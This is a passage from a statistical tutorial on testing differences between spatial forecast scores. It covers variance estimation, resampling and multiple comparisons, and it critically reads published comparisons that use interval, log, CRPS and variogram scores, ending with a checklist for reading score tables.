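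The test also misses variation that raises or lowers all the score differences on a map together, because such variation cancels out of the variogram. Suppose the score differences at any two locations, however far apart, have a correlation of 0.2 because one model does better on calm days and the whole map is calm at once. The variogram is then flat, as it would be for independent data, and the test gives almost the same standard error as the simple formula. To measure this variation, the analyst needs maps from several days.

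### Testing over time

If the forecasts cover many times, the analyst can avoid modelling the spatial correlation. For each time $t$, the analyst computes one number $d_t$, either the average score difference over the map or the difference between the two models' joint scores for the whole map. The spatial correlation affects how much $d_t$ varies over time, so the variance of the series already accounts for it.

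The Diebold–Mariano test, published in 1995, applies the statistic introduced earlier to this series. With $T$ times,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar d)\approx\frac1T\Big(\gamma_0+2\sum_{j\ge1}\gamma_j\Big),$$

where $\gamma_0$ is the variance of $d_t$ and $\gamma_j$ is its covariance with the value $j$ steps later. The test assumes that the series is stationary, so that neither its mean nor its covariances change over time.

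In the example with 100 locations and a correlation of 0.2, 50 independent days provide as much information as 240 independent score differences. If the correlation of $d_t$ between successive days is 0.5 and decays geometrically, the 50 days count as only about 17 independent days. Adding days helps much more than adding locations, which has little effect.

The estimates of the covariances $\gamma_j$ are the least reliable part of the test when $T$ is small. *ForeComp* (2026), which describes an R package, lists many versions of the test that differ in how they estimate the variance and which distribution they compare the test statistic with. The classical version for forecasts $h$ steps ahead uses covariances up to $h-1$ steps, because the errors of forecasts issued fewer than $h$ steps apart depend on some of the same unpredictable events. A simpler version divides the series into $q$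 consecutive blocks, averages the differences in each, and applies an ordinary $t$-test to the $q$ averages.

*Wind Speed Forecasting Using a Spatio-Temporal Hybrid Model* (2026) compares two models of South African wind speeds at each of ten forecast horizons, then combines the errors from all stations and horizons in a single Diebold–Mariano test. A pooled test like this is reliable only if its variance estimate accounts for correlation between stations and between horizons.

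*Equal Predictive Ability Tests Based on Panel Data* (2020) describes variance estimates that do this. They sum the products of score differences at pairs of locations, giving less weight to pairs that are farther apart. One version works with data from a single time, but it assumes that correlation fades with distance, so it also fails to account for a shift shared by the whole map.

### Resampling, and many comparisons at once

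The bootstrap estimates a standard error by recalculating the average difference on many random resamples of the data. Resampling single locations treats them as independent, which is the same mistake as using the simple formula. Resampling blocks of neighbouring locations keeps the short-range correlation, if the blocks are wide compared with the correlation range and there are enough of them.

For a series of maps, Pohle and colleagues resample blocks of consecutive times, keeping the scores for all locations and models at each time together. This preserves the correlation between locations without modelling it. They recommend blocks of about $3\lfloor N^{1/4}\rfloor$ steps for $N$ times, or 12 days for a year of daily maps, and suggest checking other lengths.

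Lindgren points out that an average over the map can hide that one model is better in one region and worse in another, so a map of local score differences is worth drawing. *A class of modular and flexible covariate-based covariance functions* (2024), a study of nonstationary spatial models, does this more coarsely, scoring 100 clusters of held-out locations separately. The main concern with testing local differences is the number of comparisons. If two models were equally good everywhere, separate 90% intervals for the score difference at 35,200 grid points would exclude zero at about 3,520 of them.

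Pohle and colleagues replace separate intervals with bands that contain all the true skill scores at once with a chosen probability. The simplest, Bonferroni bands, extend 3.3 standard errors on each side for 90% coverage of 100 skill scores, instead of the usual 1.64. Sup-t bands are narrower because they account for the correlation between the scores. But in simulations with correlation over time, sup-t bands contained all the true scores too rarely, so Pohle and colleagues recommend Bonferroni bands. With 400 scores, 400 time points and strong correlation over time, even Bonferroni bands contained all the true scores in only about 80% of simulations instead of 90%.

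They applied the method to temperature forecasts over Europe for 2022. Pangu-Weather, a machine-learned model, gives a single forecast, which a statistical method called EasyUQ turned into a probability distribution. They compared the resulting forecasts with the ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. On the CRPS averaged over the 35,200 grid points, the machine-learned forecasts were significantly better up to about 100 hours ahead, and the ensemble was better beyond about 150 hours. In between, the difference was not significant.

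Pohle and colleagues also mapped the skill at each grid point. The machine-learned forecasts gained most along coasts and in mountains, and the uncertainty was larger over the sea than over land. They present these maps only as exploratory, because their theory does not cover cases with far more grid points than days.

### When there is only one realisation

An ore body exists only once, and many spatial data sets cover a single day. In such cases, the conclusions an analyst can draw depend on the question.

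The first question is which model predicts this map better. If the held-out locations are a random sample from the area, their score differences are independent draws from the differences on this map, so the simple standard error is correct. In the example with 100 locations and a correlation of 0.2, this standard error is 0.09 times the standard deviation of a single difference.

The second question is which model would do better on another day or in a similar region. The standard error is then 0.46 times that standard deviation, and we cannot identify the part that all locations share from one map. So a significant result on one day's map is good evidence about that day but only weak evidence about the next.

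*Dynamical non-Gaussian modelling of spatial processes* (2021) compares models using the interval, log predictive and variogram scores. The last two are joint scores, which treat the held-out values as one vector. On a single map, each model therefore gets only one log score and one variogram score, and the difference between models has no standard error.

The difference in joint log scores can still be read as the logarithm of a Bayes factor. But one of two bad models can score much better than the other, so the analyst should also check whether the difference is plausible under either model.

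To judge an observed score difference, the analyst can simulate many maps from model A, score both models on each, and see where the observed difference falls among the simulated ones, then repeat this with maps from model B. Suppose a map consists of 20 independent pairs like the one in the two-location example. If the correlated forecast is true, its joint log score is better than the independent forecast's by 10.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 3.6. If the independent forecast is true, its score is better by 25.3 on average, with a standard deviation of 12.7. An observed difference near zero would be surprising in both cases and would suggest that neither model describes the data.

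Another option is to divide the region into a few widely separated blocks and calculate the joint scores for each block. This gives several nearly independent score differences for a $t$-test, but the test no longer assesses how well the forecasts capture dependence between blocks, and it has little power with only five or ten blocks.

A handful of complete maps may also be too few to tell models apart. *Validation of point process predictions with proper scoring rules* (2021) simulated spatial patterns of points and scored six models on them. With 10 observed patterns, the uncertainty in the average scores was much larger than the differences between the models. The correct model was easier to identify with 100 patterns.

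If two models' scores are indistinguishable, the simpler model is a reasonable choice. *Cross Validation for the log Gaussian Cox Process* (2026) compares models of point patterns with and without a covariate. When the covariate had no real effect, the two models' scores were practically identical, and the paper favors the model without it.

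## Interpreting published comparisons in which the scores disagree

A published comparison usually presents its results in one table, with a row for each model and a column for each score. Often no model is best in every column, and the table has no standard errors. The reader then has to judge how much of the disagreement is real from the scores' definitions and the size of the margins.

### Three scores with three winners

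In *Dynamical non-Gaussian modelling of spatial processes*, Fonseca, Lobo and Schmidt compare models of temperature and ozone on the interval, log and variogram scores. Their models describe the value at place $s$ and time $t$ roughly as

$$Y_t(s)=\mu_t(s)+\sigma\,\frac{Z_t(s)}{\sqrt{\lambda_t(s)}},$$

where $\mu$ is a mean that evolves over time, $Z$ is a Gaussian field and $\lambda$ is a positive field that controls the local variance. The main versions differ in how they treat $\lambda$:

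- The Gaussian model sets $\lambda$ to 1 everywhere.
- DynGLG, short for dynamic Gaussian–log-Gaussian, makes the logarithm of $\lambda$ a Gaussian field that varies smoothly over space and time, so some regions and periods are more variable than others.
- CovDynGLG also lets $\lambda$ depend on covariates.

If the logarithm of $\lambda$ has variance $\nu$, the deviations from the mean have a kurtosis of $3e^{\nu}$, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails are.

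Fonseca and colleagues held out 3 of 68 temperature stations in the Basque Country and 5 of 61 ozone stations in the UK. For temperature, one model has the best interval score (4.21), another the best log score (1,095) and a third the best variogram score (1,194). For ozone, the fullest model is best only on the log score.

The scores can easily disagree in this way when three forecasts are all imperfect. The table includes the independent and shifted forecasts from the two-location example, and a third whose only fault is that its standard deviations are 1.2 instead of 1.

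| Forecast | Interval score | Joint log score | Variogram score |
|---|---|---|---|
| independent | **4.68** | 2.84 | 0.182 |
| shifted | 7.53 | 2.88 | **0.077** |
| slightly wide | 4.96 | **2.39** | 0.081 |

For most purposes the slightly wide forecast is clearly the one to use, although each of the three forecasts has the best value on one score. The slightly wide forecast is within 6% of the best value on the other two scores, whereas the independent forecast is 136% worse than the best on the variogram score and the shifted forecast is 61% worse than the best on the interval score. A reader of the Basque table should therefore check how far the best forecast on each score falls behind on the others before deciding that the scores conflict.

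The scores also measure different things. The model with the best interval score has the best pair of quantiles at single stations, judged mostly on the places and days where temperature is hard to predict. The model with the best log score gives the highest density to the readings as a whole. A few extreme days can decide which model that is, because the log score is very sensitive to outliers.

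The variogram score is the hardest of the three to interpret here, partly because three stations form only three pairs. Fonseca and colleagues also use order 0.25, which compresses large differences and so discards much of the information about heavy tails. Suppose the difference between two places has a kurtosis of 8.2 ($\nu=1$), and a normal forecast gives it the right variance. At order 0.25, the normal forecast's expected score is only 4% above that of the true distribution. The models in this study differ mainly in how they treat the variance and the tails, so it is not surprising that the variogram score hardly separates them.

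The small number of stations limits all three conclusions. A model may be too warm every day at one station because of the station's altitude or surroundings, so more days of data don't show whether the model would do better at other stations. With three stations, a $t$-test on the time-averaged score differences at each station has two degrees of freedom, and the mean difference must exceed 4.3 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level. With five stations it must exceed 2.8. There are 50,116 ways to choose 3 stations out of 68, and the table shows the result for one of them. Cross-validation over the stations would show how much the winners depend on that choice.

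### What the simulations can settle

Fonseca and colleagues also simulated data, so that, unlike with real data, the true model was known. They generated one Gaussian and one non-Gaussian data set and scored the fitted models at 5 held-out sites over 303 times, or 1,515 values in all. The model that generated the data did not score best.

| Data | Score | True model | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
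| Gaussian | Log score | 4,290 | 4,283 to 4,289 |
| Gaussian | Variogram score | 4,902 | 4,883 to 4,898 |
| Non-Gaussian (DynGLG) | Log score | 4,865 | 4,860 (CovDynGLG) |
| Non-Gaussian (DynGLG) | Variogram score | 7,585 | 7,537 (CovDynGLG), 7,539 (a simpler model) |

A model with the right formula can still lose under a proper score, because the fitted model is not the true distribution. On the Gaussian data, such a model loses by at most 7 points on the log score, or 0.0046 per value. An error of about 7% in the predictive standard deviation would cause the same loss.

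Bad luck in the held-out values is a less likely explanation than errors in the estimated parameters or in averaging the density over a limited number of draws. Let $g$ be the true joint density of the held-out values and $f$ the density under a rival model. The ratio $f/g$ has an expected value of at most 1 under $g$, so by Markov's inequality the rival's log score is better by $k$ or more with probability at most $e^{-k}$. For $k=7$ that is about 1 in 1,100. The bound assumes that the log score is computed from a single joint density for all the held-out values and that $g$ is known exactly. Either kind of error would violate the second assumption.

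The variogram score has no such bound, and chance can easily explain its margins. Suppose a rival model's expected score is worse than the true model's by a small fraction $r$, and the test set contains $N$ independent differences. The relative gap between the two observed scores then has a standard deviation of about $2\sqrt{r/N}$, which is 0.8% if $r$ is 0.5% and each of the 303 times supplies one independent difference. In that case, the true model would score worse than the rival by at least 0.4%, the largest margin on the Gaussian data, about 13% of the time. The 0.6% margin on the non-Gaussian data is only slightly less likely.

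The variogram totals are also puzzlingly large. If the log score is a total over 1,515 values, it averages 2.83 per value, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4 for independent normal readings. At order 0.25, with weights of 1 and ten pairs of sites at each time, a correct forecast would then score roughly 300 in total, or 600 if each pair counts twice. The printed totals are at least eight times as large. The paper doesn't give the weights, so the weights may explain the gap, or the score may use different pairs or a different order than it appears to.

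On Gaussian data, the more flexible models do about as well as the Gaussian one, which supports the paper's claim that the general model can recover simpler ones. Adding covariates to the variance did no visible harm when the data did not need them. However, one simulated data set with margins of 0.02% to 0.6% cannot establish the order of the models within each column. These simulations also do not show whether a variogram score at five sites can identify the right model. A few hundred repetitions, along the lines of Alexander and colleagues' experiment, would show this.

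In the simulations, some wrong models beat the right one by at least a few points on the log score or half a percent on the variogram score, so leads of that size in the real data are weak evidence that a model is better. For ozone, the fullest model has the best log score, but this deserves weight only if its margin is well above those in the simulations.

### A competition with marginal scores only

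In *A Case Study Competition Among Methods for Analyzing Large Spatial Data* (Heaton, Datta and colleagues, 2019), twelve research teams each applied their own method to the same two data sets. One contained land surface temperatures that a satellite measured on 4 August 2016, on a grid of 500 by 300 points. The other was a simulated Gaussian field with an exponential covariance on the same grid. The organisers created realistic gaps by hiding the points that cloud covered two days later, which left 105,569 observations for fitting and more than 42,000 for testing in each data set.

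The teams submitted a prediction and a 95% interval or standard error for each hidden point. The organisers computed the root-mean-square error, the CRPS, the interval score and the coverage. For the CRPS, they assumed that each predictive distribution was normal and derived its standard deviation from the interval where a team gave no standard error. The table shows six of the twelve methods on the satellite data. The last column, which is not in the original, is the interval score divided by the typical error.

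| Method | Typical error | CRPS | Interval score | Coverage | Interval score ÷ typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPDE | 1.53 | 0.83 | 8.85 | 97% | 5.8 |
| Nearest-neighbour process | 1.64 | 0.85 | 7.57 | 95% | 4.6 |
| Lattice kriging | 1.68 | 0.87 | 7.55 | 96% | 4.5 |
| Periodic embedding | 1.79 | 0.91 | 7.44 | 93% | 4.2 |
| Local approximate Gaussian process | 2.08 | 1.17 | 10.81 | 83% | 5.2 |
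| Gapfill | 1.86 | 1.17 | 34.78 | 36% | 18.7 |

The CRPS ranks SPDE first, and the interval score ranks periodic embedding first. The ratio in the last column explains much of this disagreement. It is 4.68 for a correct normal forecast with the same standard deviation everywhere. If the standard deviation varies and the forecast captures this variation, the ratio is lower, because the typical error gives more weight to difficult locations than the average interval width does. Periodic embedding has larger errors than SPDE, but its intervals reflect those errors well. SPDE has the best point predictions, and its intervals contain enough observations overall, but they are either too wide where prediction is easy or too narrow where it is hard.

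On the simulated data, SPDE's intervals were more than twice as wide as necessary. Its typical error was 0.86, close to the best (0.83), but its coverage rounded to 100% and its interval score was 7.81. Almost no values fell outside the intervals, so nearly all of that score comes from their width. A correct interval for a typical error of 0.86 is about 3.4 wide.

Gapfill and the local approximate Gaussian process tie on the CRPS at 1.17, but Gapfill's interval score is more than three times as large. Gapfill's intervals contain only 36% of the observations, so its forecast is close to a single number, and its CRPS is not far below its mean absolute error of 1.33. The CRPS therefore mostly reflects how accurate that number is, while the interval score heavily penalises the many observations outside the intervals. On the simulated data, Gapfill's intervals contain only 44% of the observations,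 so narrow intervals are by far the more likely cause of its large interval score there. Heaton and colleagues suggest that wide intervals may be partly responsible.

None of the competition's scores measures dependence between locations. The local approximate Gaussian process fits a separate small model around each location and so provides no covariance between its predictions, but this doesn't affect its scores. Someone who needs the uncertainty in a county's average temperature, which depends on that covariance, could not choose a method from these tables.

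The averages also depend mostly on points that are easy to predict. In the simulated data, 36,106 of the 44,431 test points fell into the class nearest to the training data and only 259 into the farthest. The leading methods differed little at short distances but more at the longest, where the gaps were larger in the CRPS than in the typical error.

Heaton and colleagues call their results suggestive rather than conclusive, since they had only one real and one simulated data set and some teams spent more effort than others. Most teams had to assume an exponential covariance, which was right for the simulated data but not for the satellite data, so a good score on the satellite data may mean only that an approximation happened to suit them. The paper gives no standard errors, and because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, the effective sample size is far below 42,740. The interval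 scores of 7.44, 7.55 and 7.57 are therefore effectively tied, but Gapfill's intervals clearly failed.

### A better variogram score without better dependence

Pereira, Clarotto and Desassis (2026), in *Prediction of Spatio-Temporal Data on Meshed Surfaces Using Advection-Diffusion SPDEs*, report both the CRPS and the variogram score, and the two scores agree. They model global atmospheric aerosol, using a reconstruction of three days in December 2024 with a map every three hours. They compare a model in which aerosol spreads only by diffusion with one in which the observed wind also carries it. Both use readings at 5,000 of the 163,842 points of a global mesh.

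The model with wind reduced the typical prediction error by about 6%. It improved the CRPS by 4% and the variogram score by 6%, and Pereira and colleagues conclude that it captures the spatial dependence more accurately. That may be true, but the variogram score is weak evidence for it, because better predictions at single locations also improve that score.

They use order 2, for which we can calculate the effect. Let $V$ be the variance of the difference between two locations before anyone uses the readings, and $s^2$ its variance given the readings. A calibrated normal forecast has an expected score for that pair of

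$$4Vs^2-2s^4 .$$

Suppose the model with wind has forecast errors that are 6% smaller everywhere but no better correlated, so the standard deviation $s$ falls by 6%. The expected variogram score then falls by 6% if the readings explain 30% of the variance of the difference, by 8% if they explain half, and by almost 12% if they explain nearly all of it. The whole improvement in the variogram score could therefore come from better means.

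The choice of pairs strengthens this doubt. Pereira and colleagues computed the score on 32 random sets of 5,000 locations and weighted all pairs equally. Only 0.6% of random pairs on a sphere the size of the Earth are less than 1,000 km apart. The observation points are roughly 320 km apart on average, so forecast errors more than 1,000 km apart are probably almost independent. The score for such a pair depends on the mean and variance at each location and hardly at all on the dependence between the two locations.

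They could isolate the dependence by scoring only neighbouring locations, or by comparing the two dependence structures with the same marginal distributions, as Choi and colleagues did for their forecasts. The 32 sets together cover 98% of the mesh on the same three days, so the spread of their scores reflects the choice of locations, not differences between weather situations. Still, the model with wind predicted this episode better, at single locations and over all pairs. In a separate test without any new readings, its typical error over the next six time steps was 3% lower.

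### Changing the score used for training

Analysts can also compare scores by training the same model on each one. Lang and colleagues did this with AIFS-CRPS, a global machine-learned weather model. They trained three versions on reconstructed weather from 1979 to 2020 and compared their eight-member ensemble forecasts for 2022. One version minimised the CRPS at single grid points, and another minimised the energy score of the whole map. The third minimised a graph energy score, which applies the energy score to each grid point and its 16 nearest neighbours, plus a small contribution from the whole-map score.

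Forecast skill did not differ noticeably between the versions outside the tropics. In the tropics, the version trained on the graph energy score did best, and the one trained on the whole-map energy score did somewhat worse than the others. These results were the same under the CRPS, the energy score and the graph energy score, so they do not depend on testing each model with the score it was trained on.

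They then trained twelve smaller models with different objectives and examined the forecasts' spectra, which show how much variation occurs at each spatial scale. Training on the CRPS at single points or on the whole-map energy score left the small scales poorly constrained. Objectives that scored several scales separately gave more realistic maps. One of these combined the CRPS, which fixes the level of the field, with a *graph variogram score*, which compares each grid point with its neighbours.

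The differences among the scale-aware objectives were small. The weight given to each scale and variable mattered at least as much as the kind of score. Adding such weights to objectives based on the spectrum made the results very similar to those of the multi-scale objectives. An improvement credited to one score in a table may therefore come from the weights.

The study does not show whether the variogram term improves forecasts, because Lang and colleagues compared the twelve models only on their spectra. A forecast can have the right amount of variation at every scale and still put each storm in the wrong place. Lang and colleagues also note that the models were small, had a low resolution (about one degree) and were trained for a short time.

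Disagreement between scores can help find a fault in a single model. *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models* (2026), a study of how drivers follow the car in front, fits one model twice, by minimising the energy score and then the variogram score of order 0.5. It treats similar parameter estimates as a sign that the model represents correlation over time adequately.

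The same method works for spatial data. Suppose an analyst fits the two-location example with a model that wrongly assumes zero correlation and whose only parameter is the standard deviation, shared by both locations. Minimising the log score gives a standard deviation of 1, which is correct for each location. Minimising the variogram score gives 0.45, because independent values need a much smaller spread to differ as little as the correlated ones do. The gap between the estimates reveals the missing correlation. Agreement between estimates is weaker evidence that a model is right, because both scores may be insensitive to the same error.

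### A checklist for reading a score table

1. Count the held-out locations and the separate times or weather situations, and check how far the locations are from the data. Three stations observed for a year are still three stations.
2. Look up whether the log score is joint or marginal, because only the joint score tests dependence.
3. Look for the variogram score's order, weights and pairs. *An Interpretable Low-Rank State-Space Model for Multi-Horizon Simulation* (2026), a study of regional temperature, gives all three: order 0.5, equal weights divided by the number of pairs, and every pair within a fixed subset of 512 grid cells. It uses the same cells for the energy score.
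4. Check which kind of dependence the variogram score measures. Landry and colleagues compute one version between weather variables at the same station and another between neighbouring stations, and a good value for one says little about the other.
5. Divide totals by the number of readings or pairs and see whether the result is plausible for the spread of the data. If it is not, the formula probably differs from the usual one.
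6. Compare the margins with the standard errors. If there are none, look for another sense of scale, such as the gap between a true and a wrong model in the study's own simulations.
7. Divide the 95% interval score by the root-mean-square error. For forecasts that are roughly normal, a ratio well above 4.7 points to intervals that are too narrow, too wide or badly distributed over the locations. Coverage helps to tell which.
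8. If the variogram score improved, check whether the CRPS or the typical error improved too. If so, look for a test that holds the marginal distributions fixed before crediting the dependence.
9. Check that every model had the same held-out values and the same number of draws, and that the table includes a simple reference forecast. Without one, the best model in the table may still be a poor one.
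10. Give most weight to the score closest to the intended use. The regional temperature study also applies the CRPS to the size of the area with unusually warm temperatures, which turns a joint forecast into one number per map. Someone planning for heat over a whole region would learn more from that column than from an average over single grid cells.
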